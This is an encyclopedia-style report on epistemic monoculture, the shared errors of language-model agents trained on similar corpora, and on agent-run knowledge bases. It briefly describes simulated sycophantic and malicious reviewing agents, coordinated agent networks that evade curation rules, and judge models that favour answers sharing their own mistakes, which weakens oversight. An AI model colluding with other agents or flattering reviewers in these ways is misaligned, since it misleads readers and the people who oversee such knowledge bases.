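# Epistemic monoculture among language model agents trained on the same corpus

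## Knowledge bases written and judged by language models

Epistemic monoculture is a state in which most contributors to a body of knowledge share the same sources, assumptions and blind spots. The idea matters more now that language models write, review and rate claims in forums and reference works, because developers train most of these models on largely the same text. When fifty such contributors endorse a claim, it may have passed fifty independent checks, or all fifty may have absorbed it from a single source in training.

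A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, a fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Its developer trains it on a corpus, an enormous body of writing, much of it from the public internet, by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions are good. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it search, post and call other programs without a person approving each step. This section concerns agents that write, review or rate claims. Two such agents can have different owners, names and instructions but run on the same model, or on two models trained on much the same corpus.

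A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces fluently and presents as fact. The wording doesn't show that it is false, and the model may invent a source for it. A model can also repeat a mistake from its corpus. A shared error occurs when two or more models give the same wrong answer to the same question, whatever the cause. An omission is a true and relevant claim that contributors fail to state or recognise. Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because there is no sentence to dispute.

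### How a claim gets in

A shared knowledge base is a store of claims that many contributors add to and many readers consult. A contributor proposes a claim, others review it, and rules determine whether it stays and how prominently it appears. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) sets out such rules for a knowledge base run by agents, in enough detail to trace a claim through the process.

An agent submits a "chunk", a short piece of text that can stand alone. The software checks its format, looks for duplicates and notifies agents that follow the topic. Established agents then have a limited time to object, which in Johnson's example is three hours on a low-sensitivity topic and six on a high-sensitivity one. Under the default rule, the chunk becomes part of the knowledge base if none of them objects in that time.

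An objection sends the chunk to a formal vote. Reviewers may discuss the chunk first. Each then votes for, against or neutral and gives a reason from a fixed list, without seeing the other votes until the poll closes. Each vote is weighted by the agent's reputation score, which is based on its past behaviour and rises when its own contributions are accepted or its vote matches the final decision. If the weighted vote is inconclusive, another agent acts as arbiter and judges whether the process was fair, not whether the claim is true. Trusted agents can dispute an accepted chunk later, and a new panel can then retract it.

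A reviewer in this scheme may make an external check by testing the claim against something other than the contributors' opinions, such as a measurement or an archive, but the rules do not require it. An agent that files a dispute must attach evidence, but other agents decide what the evidence is worth. Johnson acknowledges that rules about conduct cannot catch a hallucination submitted in good faith, because the agent has broken no rule.

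### Where agents already contribute

The largest gathering of agents so far is Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site meant only for agents, which opened in January 2026. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from some 185,000 active agents between 27 January and 6 October 2026. Agents vote posts up or down, the feed can rank posts by the resulting score, and agents that win approval earn "karma", a simple reputation score. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 and then fell to less than a tenth of that, though the site still received roughly 10,000 new posts a day at the end of the period.

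People are more involved in Moltbook than its premise suggests. They write the instructions that their agents follow. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which traced 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 human operators, or 88 per person. Wiz also found that the site had no way to verify that an account was acting autonomously. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* that some posts may come from people.

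Moltbook is not a reference work either. An upvote there records approval, which can have little to do with truth. Still, agents share practical knowledge on such sites. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that found a security hole in a shared instruction file and published a warning. Within 24 hours, another agent had built and shared a tool to check for the problem.

AIngram is closer to an encyclopedia in purpose and has far less demonstrated use. It is an open-source knowledge base for agents, and its developer is building the rules described above into it. Johnson (2026), in *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems*, tested its system for alerting agents to new material on 1,000 synthetic chunks and 50 agents. The test shows that the software runs, but it isn't evidence of a large community. In the design, human operators answer for their agents,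 and human administrators serve as a last resort for chunks frozen by repeated disputes. Hivebook, a similar wiki, lets people read but only registered agents write, and agents vote to confirm or contradict each entry.

On Korean Wikipedia, by contrast, people start every contribution and are responsible for it. Since spring 2025, editors there have been able to use WikiVault, a community-built tool that drafts articles with a language model. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* that only 55 editors, most of them veterans, used it in its first ten months, but they produced 11.1% of new articles and 27% of all added text with it. Almost all of this was translation from English Wikipedia.

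Editors using the tool are told that they must review its output, but their habits vary. One compared the draft with both the English original and a second machine translation. Another usually published at once and listed the article for later review. The backlog grew until one interviewee counted 3,366 articles in the category for unreviewed translations, and on 23 February 2026 the community introduced a daily limit per user. Some editors worried that Korean Wikipedia might become a mirror of the English one, which proofreading would not prevent. Song and colleagues report that editors were carrying over English Wikipedia's judgements about what to include and how to present it, along with the facts. Everyone can identify English Wikipedia as the common source in this case, but a shared training corpus is much harder to see.

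### Agreement from training, from reading and from collusion

Suppose forty agents confirm the same false claim within an hour and none reject it. They may all have learned it from the same text during training. The later ones may have followed the first few. Or one operator may have set up all forty accounts to get the claim accepted. These causes need different remedies, but the tally is the same in each case.

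Agents trained on the same text would give the same answer even if they had no contact with one another. Johnson calls the assessments of agents that share a model "correlated draws from the same distribution", so the fortieth assessment adds little to the first. Strictly, monoculture means only agreement that comes from shared training rather than contact, and this report uses the word that way from here on.

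Agents that read one another can converge from quite different starting points through conformity, which is a change in an agent's answer caused by seeing the answers of others. *MoltNet* (2026), an analysis of 148,000 Moltbook agents over one month, found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and came to follow the norms of the community they were posting in. Hiding votes until the poll closes is a sensible defence against copying, but it doesn't change beliefs the voters already held.

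Agents collude when they coordinate to produce a result regardless of what each would have answered alone. This is easy where one person can run 88 accounts, and the natural defences are identity checks and a fee for opening accounts. Johnson concedes that a coordinated network whose members each obey every rule would evade the protocol.

*Deliberative Curation* simulates 100 agents of seven types. These include lazy agents that approve everything, sycophants that follow the voter with the highest reputation, malicious agents, broken agents, and honest agents that vote according to a chunk's true quality. None of the types represents honest agents that share a false belief, so the simulation tests defences against copying and manipulation but not against monoculture.

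*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which reports experiments with coordination games, makes a related distinction between "primary" monoculture, the similarity that agents start with, and "strategic" monoculture, the similarity they adopt because matching others is rewarded. Moltbook's agents run on a common software framework, read one another all day and often have the same owner, so agreement observed there cannot be attributed to training alone. A cleaner test is to question agents separately, without showing them other answers or rewarding them for matching. Even then, two agents that are both right will agree, so shared errors are better evidence of monoculture than agreement alone. How much overlap in errors should be surprising is also disputed. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that it depends on what the analyst assumes independence looks like.

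### Where the term comes from

In farming, a monoculture is a single crop grown over a wide area, which one disease can wipe out. Computer security researchers borrowed the term for networks of identical machines. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) applied it to decisions, defining algorithmic monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They also showed that it can do harm even when no shock hits all the decision-makers at once.

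Their model has two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. Each firm can make its own list or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the second candidate on the list the first firm used. If it had made its own list, it would often have ranked a different candidate first and hired that person. When the lists are equally accurate, the advantage of a separate list is the average gap in quality between a list's first and second candidates, counted only in cases where the two lists rank different candidates first. Under many standard models of ranking, that gap is positive.

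A more accurate algorithm makes up for some of this loss, but not always all of it. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how the rankings behave, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt whatever its rival does, even though both firms would do better on average if neither adopted it. The size of the damage is open to question. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there does not look grave, but it does not settle the question for other models of monoculture.

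Few organisations use exactly the same algorithm, but many build theirs from the same parts. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) therefore widened the term "algorithmic monoculture" to cover systems that share components, such as training data, and shifted attention from the firms to the people they judge. Their measure divides the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated. For example, if two systems each fail one person in ten, unrelated failures would lead both to fail one person in a hundred. If they always fail the same people, both fail one person in ten, and the measure is 10.

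To test the effect of shared data, Bommasani and colleagues trained groups of simple models on records about people, such as credit files and census answers. The models in some groups all learned from the same records, while in other groups each model had separate records drawn from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical, but models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often. Sharing a large pretrained model gave mixed results. On photographs of faces, the failures of models built on a shared pretrained model overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch on the face data, perhaps because broader training kept them from learning the quirks of a small dataset.

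Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, describe the failure as a "shared blind spot" and give a case that can be illustrated with numbers. If a group makes up one in a thousand of the population, and several models learn from the same random sample of a thousand people, the chance that the sample contains nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. When that happens, all the models may fail the group together, however accurate they are on everyone else, because nothing in their data distinguishes the group.

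Research on monoculture has only recently extended from hiring to knowledge. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of epistemic monocultures that favour certain ways of gathering information, framing problems and weighing evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) applies the phrase to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that made similar forecasting errors, and lists overlapping training text as one of several possible causes. Two firms cannot hire the same person, but any number of agents can accept the same claim, so the theorem about hiring does not apply to a knowledge base without changes. The concern about joint failure still applies, because a second opinion is useful only if it can be right when the first is wrong.

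### A hundred agents and an archive

The example used from here on is a knowledge base with 100 agents. Ninety of them learned from a corpus that is wrong on one question in ten, and all ninety repeat its errors. The other ten can consult an archive and are always right. No agent lies, colludes or sees another's answer before giving its own.

In a simplified example, a hundred agents answer 1,000 questions. On 900 of them, all the agents give the same correct answer. On the other 100, ninety agents give the same wrong answer and ten give the right one. Real models overlap less neatly, and real archives contain mistakes, but the example keeps the essential features. By ordinary standards the panel is excellent, since every agent is right at least 90% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for majority voting, implies that the majority of a hundred such agents would almost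 certainly be right if their errors were independent.

The software that runs the knowledge base cannot open the archive, and the ten agents that can are not labeled. The software has only the answers, the votes and each agent's voting record to determine which answer to show first and whose vote should count for more next time. After a year, which answers will rank highest on those 100 questions, and which agents will have the highest reputation?

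## Why separately built models share the same errors

The ninety agents in the example share their errors by assumption. Real models come from rival companies that keep their methods secret, so any overlap in their mistakes needs an explanation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar internal design as possible causes, but does not separate their effects. Some models may also learn from text that other models wrote.

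These causes act at different stages of building a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in its corpus. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The architecture is the arrangement of calculations inside the model, and almost every current language model uses a version of the transformer.

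### How a gap becomes a confident answer

During pretraining, a model scores well when it gives high probability to the words that come next in the text, whether or not they are true. If most pages on a topic repeat the same falsehood, that falsehood is the most likely continuation. Separately built models whose corpora contain those pages will therefore both reproduce it if they have learned their corpora well.

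Gaps in a training corpus cause errors less directly. Suppose the corpus contains many references to medical papers but mentions one particular paper only once or twice. The model learns that a reference usually has several surnames, a title in a certain style, and a journal that suits the subject. When a user asks for the rarely mentioned paper, the model has little specific text to draw on, but it still gives every possible next word a probability, based on that general pattern. The software picks a likely word and adds it to the text, and the model then predicts the next one. The finished reference looks like any other, with no sign of which parts were recalled and which came from the general pattern.

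In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it gave the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8%, but the right authors only 51.7%. Otherwise, it typically got the first author right and made up the rest. Other papers often cite a work by its first author alone, so the remaining names are presumably rarer in the corpus.

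Models also seem more likely to fabricate information outright when the corpus contains little about a topic. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o on mental health topics, in which the model fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. The test used public familiarity as a stand-in for how often a topic appears in the corpus, which outsiders cannot count.

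### When models invent the same thing

When a model lacks a specific fact, it fills the gap with a general pattern, which also comes from the corpus. If the corpus strongly favours one filler, every model that has learned the pattern will tend to choose it. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, found signs of this in computer code. Programmers who use the language Rust borrow packages of ready-made code called crates. Rust's built-in library is divided into modules, and code refers to modules and crates in much the same form, so a model can easily mistake one for the other. In tests on 2,794 coding tasks, different models referred to non-existent crates at similar rates, and the invented crates fell into four recurring patterns, which Zheng and colleagues interpreted as structured confusions. This suggests that the models share some tendencies, though similar rates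 do not by themselves show that they invented the same names.

Invented references seem to vary a good deal. Fifty of the passages that Topaz and colleagues used had appeared in print with a fabricated reference, and the models rarely reproduced it. The average similarity between the title a model gave and the fabricated title was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison does not measure how much the models differ from one another. But *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models give inconsistent author lists for references they have made up and accurate ones for real references. If a model does not repeat its own invented reference, another model is unlikely to produce it.

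How often models invent the same detail may depend on how many plausible options there are. A model that gets a module name wrong has only a few plausible names to choose from, compared with thousands for an invented paper title. Reviewers who must accept or reject a claim have only two options, so they can easily agree even when their reasons differ.

The best-known demonstration that language models invent matching answers is *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 13 models from four families wrote multiple-choice questions about things that do not exist and marked one of four options as correct. One question was about which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith". The models then answered one another's questions in a fresh session and chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They chose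 it 86% of the time when the question's writer had first composed a paragraph about the imaginary concept, although the answering model never saw the paragraph.

Some of this comes from test-writing habits. In the questions that followed a paragraph, the option marked as the answer was usually the longest. But always choosing the longest option would have scored below 86%, and three AI researchers who tried to guess the answers did much worse than the models.

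Zhou and colleagues then looked for the cause. Base versions of two small models did about as well as the post-trained versions, so post-training was not necessary. Most models from before ChatGPT did little better than chance, even one much larger than those two, so size did not explain the difference. They suspect the corpus, but they inferred this by elimination, and the older models may have failed because they were bad at multiple-choice questions in general.

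Models can also misread a question in the same way. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked a Claude model and a Gemini model to estimate how strongly each of several features affects an outcome, such as a house price, when the other features stay the same. The two models' errors had a correlation of at least 0.93, and averaging 20 answers from one model was no more accurate than using a single answer. Much of the error arose because both models misread the question, not because they lacked a fact. They reported how each feature relates to the outcome by itself. For example, houses with more rooms cost more, but partly because they are larger. Changing the wording of the request did not fix the problem.

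### Corpus or architecture

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that the output of four model families about the world's writing systems deviated from the facts in similar ways. It argues that web text must be the cause because the models have almost nothing else in common. This overstates their differences, since the models probably also share the transformer architecture and similar post-training methods.

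In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined which traits predict shared errors among 349 models on a public leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. After adjusting for accuracy and other traits, this rate was 7.6 percentage points higher for pairs with the same architecture and 6.6 points higher for pairs with the same developer. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. These are correlations, and they don't separate the effect of architecture from that of training data. Many models on such leaderboards are modified copies of a few published base models, so two with the same architecture often have the same corpus too.

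In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of post-training data, repeating every combination three times with different random seeds. They then scored the models on 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

Models built on the same base had more similar biases than models with the same post-training data, which suggests that the post-training data was not the main source of the biases. Grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by post-training data scored 0.028 on a measure of how cleanly a grouping divides the models, where 1 is the best score and values near 0 indicate heavy overlap. Both scores are low, so much of the variation follows neither grouping. Itzhak and colleagues found the same ordering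 in publicly available models built on Llama 2 and Mistral.

The experiment indicates that these biases arise mainly before post-training, but it cannot separate the effect of the corpus from that of the architecture, because OLMo and T5 differ in both. Pretraining one architecture on several corpora would test this directly, but Itzhak and colleagues call that "costly and unrealistic". Bommasani and colleagues did vary the training data, but only in the small models described earlier. False beliefs about the world may also have a different origin from cognitive biases.

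### Ten thousand random strings

Models might also share habits that have nothing to do with facts. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly about polling models, tested for such habits with questions that have no right answer. Each prompt showed a model one of 10,000 randomly generated 32-character strings, introduced it as a random sequence, and told the model to choose (A), (B), (C) or (D). The options had no content. If models agreed only because of shared knowledge, they should have agreed here no more often than chance.

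The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which allows for how often each model uses each letter:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two models agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Several pairs scored above 0, and the highest value was about 0.35. If both models used the four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean they agreed on about 51% of the strings instead of the 25% expected by chance.

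Denisov-Blanch and colleagues repeated the test at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely answer. At temperature 1, it draws an answer at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Mostly the same pairs agreed at both settings.

They attribute the agreement to "shared inductive biases", meaning leanings in how models respond that do not depend on knowledge. The result shows that common factual knowledge cannot be the only reason models agree, but it does not identify the source of the leanings. They could come from the models' architecture, but also from the post-training the models had been through or from the multiple-choice tests that their corpora presumably all contained.

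### Answer letters, prompts and seeds

Some apparent agreement between models has more mundane causes. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models from ten families on 500 exam questions. Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B answered "A" 81% of the time. A model like that tends to get the questions whose correct answer is "A" right together, which can look like shared knowledge.

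To separate the effect of answer letters from that of question content, Ali asked each question four times, with the correct option at a different letter each time. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern in which questions models got right together followed the correct option's letter rather than the question. Only a smaller pattern remained when Llama-3.2-1B was excluded. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions, the remaining pattern was borderline statistically significant. It came mainly from two pairs of nearly identical models, though Llama-3.2-1B may also have contributed.

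Ali also tested how seeds and prompts affect single models. When all the questions in a test run had the same random seed, a draw that favoured "B" could favour it on many questions at once, so unrelated questions appeared linked. Putting the same worked examples before every question in a run also created links, partly because one model, Llama-3-8B, tended to copy the letters of the example answers. When every answer had its own seed and the examples stayed the same from run to run, Ali detected no links in any of 12 sets of runs.

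Seeds cannot explain the random-string result, because at temperature 0 there is no random draw. A fixed preference for one letter cannot explain it either, because kappa corrects for that. If two models each answer "A" to 70% of the strings and "B" to the rest, regardless of what the string contains, they will agree 58% of the time, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0. The instructions were the same for every string, so they cannot by themselves make two models change their answers together from one string to the next.

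The models must therefore have reacted to the strings in similar ways, possibly through the copying that Ali observed. If each character is equally likely to be any of the 94 printable ASCII characters, about three-quarters of the strings will contain at least one capital A, B, C or D. Two models that both tend to choose a letter they have just seen would then agree more often than chance. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues do not report reordering the options or checking how the answers varied with the characters, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, the models share a bias, but a shallow one that may matter little when the options have meaning.

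Ali's results also do not show that models rarely share false beliefs. The analysis looks for patterns among questions that divide the models, so it leaves out any question that all 24 got wrong. It would therefore miss a falsehood that every model accepts, which is the worst kind of shared error for a knowledge base. It also records only whether an answer was wrong, not which wrong option the model chose.

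### What post-training adds

Post-training is easier to isolate, because some developers release a model both before and after it. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) used such releases to study "generative monoculture", in which a model's outputs vary less, in some respect, than the human writing it learned from. This narrowing within a single model is connected to epistemic monoculture, which describes a group of contributors, if different models narrow towards the same answers.

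Wu and colleagues collected ten Goodreads reviews of each of 742 books and had models write up to ten more for each book. A separate program scored how positive each review was. The researchers then counted the books whose reviews averaged above 0.95 out of 1, meaning almost uniform praise.

| Who wrote the reviews | Books with almost uniform praise |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama-2, a base model | 5.9% |
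| Vicuna, which is Llama-2 trained further on example conversations | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat, which is Llama-2 trained further with human feedback | 82.1% |

The base model's figure was close to that of the human reviewers, so most of the narrowing happened after pretraining. The critical opinions were probably in the corpus, but the finished assistant seldom expressed them. The figure was 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Asking Llama-2-chat to write as a particular person lowered its figure from 82.1% to 58.1%, still far above the human level.

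A narrower range of answers can also be better. On programming problems, the models' correct solutions resembled one another more than people's did, but the models' attempts succeeded more than twice as often as the average human attempt. People prefer code that works, so training on their preferences favours correct code, although the same training favours praise when the subject is a book that readers disagree about.

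The study's evidence is weaker on which part of post-training is responsible. Wu and colleagues mainly blame human feedback, but Vicuna and Llama-2-chat were also trained on different conversations. The researchers also had to assume that the Goodreads reviews were in the models' training data.

Different companies' models could narrow towards the same answers because the people who rate them have similar tastes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to prefer the answer a base model finds more likely, even when both answers are equally correct. Collecting more ratings does not remove this preference. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study in which training on example answers preserved variety, while training on preferences reduced it. After preference training, 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA,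 a test built around popular misconceptions, got answers that all had the same meaning.

The clearest case of a shared quirk that did not come mainly from pretraining is in fiction. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 11 words occurred in 88.3% of them. The words included the names Elias and Elara, lighthouses and clockmakers. They are uncommon in published literature and pretraining data but appear in a set of preference data that all current models have probably learned from, though lighthouse stories are a small minority of that set. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A false claim in a small, widely used dataset could also spread to many models this way.

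Post-training does not always reduce variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, training on example answers sometimes left models more varied than the human data and sometimes less, depending on the model and the dataset. Some measurements also exaggerate how alike models are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a claim that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. The original comparison used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and any two answers to the same request will look similar against that baseline. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the "hivemind" is real.

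*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely changed how much they favoured predictable writing when judging. A reviewing agent's preference for familiar claims may therefore come from pretraining.

### Learning from other models' answers

Developers also train models on text that other models produced. Vicuna learned from people's conversations with ChatGPT. Its book reviews were much more positive than its base model's, and closer to the uniformly positive reviews from OpenAI's models. Vicuna may have inherited this habit from ChatGPT, but example conversations written by people might have had the same effect. To find out, researchers could train two copies of one base model, one on a chatbot's answers and the other on human answers to the same questions.

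*Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites a finding that models acting as judges favour the work of models related to them by training data or ancestry. But training on the same chatbot conversations does not make models interchangeable. Itzhak and colleagues examined Llama 2 and Mistral models. Some from each family had learned from the same conversations, but the models still grouped mainly by base model.

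Kim and colleagues found that when Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The models appear to be related, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. The two may share a base model, or one may have been trained on the other's answers, but the test scores aren't enough to tell which.

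### Separating the causes without the training data

Even full access to the training data would not always show why models share an error. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe in *OLMoTrace* a tool that searches the published training data of the OLMo models for passages that match a model's output word for word. They warn against treating a match as the cause of the output. The tool also helps little when an error comes from a gap in the data, because an invented answer may have no matching passage.

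For most models, outsiders cannot run even this search. Some companies release a model for download but not its corpus, so Zhou and colleagues could not check their suspicion about pretraining even for the downloadable Mistral model. Researchers can still compare a model before and after post-training, so they know most about that stage. Corpus and architecture are much harder to separate, because developers usually change both between model families. Ali notes that the 24 models in that study differ in architecture, family, size and training data.

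Anyone choosing models to review a knowledge base has the same difficulty, because they can pick models from different companies but usually cannot check how much the training corpora overlap. If they had picked text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, the models would have come from two developers but given the same wrong answer to almost every question that both got wrong.

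## Measuring how far models' errors overlap

Kim and colleagues measured how alike text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 are by comparing their wrong answers. How often the models agree overall is less informative, because two models whose errors are independent and that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions.

Researchers therefore concentrate on errors. Some count how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Others calculate the error correlation, the degree to which two models are wrong on the same questions, or the rate of false agreement, in which both models accept the same false claim. To judge whether a result is high, they need a null model, which is an assumption about how often models would agree if only stated factors, such as accuracy, linked them. The same set of answers can look like a severe monoculture or almost none, depending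 on the null model.

### The same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used answers from two public leaderboards, covering more than 350 models released by mid-2025. HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford University, supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If each had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. The other leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Models on that leaderboard chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, against 13% for random picking. Every pair of models on Hugging Face matched more often than random picking would predict, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

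Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because many exam questions include a wrong option designed to catch people who half understand the topic. Two students who have never met will often both choose it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive.

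*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter null model that preserves how often each model picks each wrong letter, so it accounts for agreement that arises because two models both favor "A". It compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on the same 12 questions and gave the same wrong answer to six of them (50%). The null model predicted 27%, but with only 12 questions the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was significant when GPT-4.1 was paired with either of the two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This null model still does not account for some wrong options being more tempting than others.

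Shared wrong answers distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each developer on HELM and used its answers as the key for grading the other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. An agent that reviews claims from its own knowledge is prone to the same errors.

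They also had 20 models rate résumés for jobs, and simulated a market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' rankings were independent, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, in which case the models' agreement was correct.

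### Allowing for accuracy

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a single score for how much two models agree on both right and wrong answers. The score is designed not to rise just because both models are accurate. An older measure, error consistency, also adjusts for accuracy, but it counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if their answers differ. CAPA has the same form as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracy.

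Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they are independent, both will be right on 64%. Both will be wrong on 4%, and on a third of those they will choose the same wrong option, which adds 1.3%. Chance agreement is therefore 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 75% of the questions, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a model split 51–49 between two options counts as close to one split 49–51.

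Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, all released by early 2025. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with their measure, so errors overlapped most among the most accurate models, which people would most want as reviewers.

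Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

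### Error correlation in forecasts and in newer models

Forecasts allow a finer measure of error, because a model can be slightly wrong or badly wrong. For the first study in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Metaculus. The error was the model's probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, with a mean of 0.77. All three models tended to overestimate how likely events were. The models may have read about some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three got right with near certainty. The mean correlation was then 0.78.

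These figures probably overstate what the models have in common. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and always answer 50%. Both are too high by 0.5 when the event does not happen and too low by 0.5 when it does, so their errors have a correlation of 1 even though they share no false belief. Ordinary uncertainty about the future raises the correlation between models' errors in the same way. Spiro compares 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

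The models in that study are also old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and marked each answer only as right or wrong. The average error correlation was 0.46 on a mix of mostly easy tests and 0.38 on a harder one. It was a little higher for models from the same family (0.53 and 0.40) than for models from different families (0.46 and 0.38). The two studies measure different kinds of error, so the drop from 0.77 does not mean that newer models' errors overlap less.

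Correlations between pairs can also hide failures that all the models share. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each gets two wrong. If the first misses questions 1 and 2, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 and 4, any two models share one miss. This is the overlap expected by chance, so every error correlation is 0, even though all three models miss question 1. If the third model misses questions 2 and 3 instead, any two still share one miss and the correlations are still 0, but no question is missed by all three.

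Chen looked for such joint failures in a larger pool of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on a little over 2% of problems. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a universal failure. Still, anyone who measured only pairwise correlations between a knowledge base's reviewers would risk underestimating how often all of them are wrong together.

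### From correlation to false agreement

The most direct measure of damage to a knowledge base is how often two reviewers both accept the same false claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a formula that relates this rate to each model's accuracy and the correlation between the models' errors.

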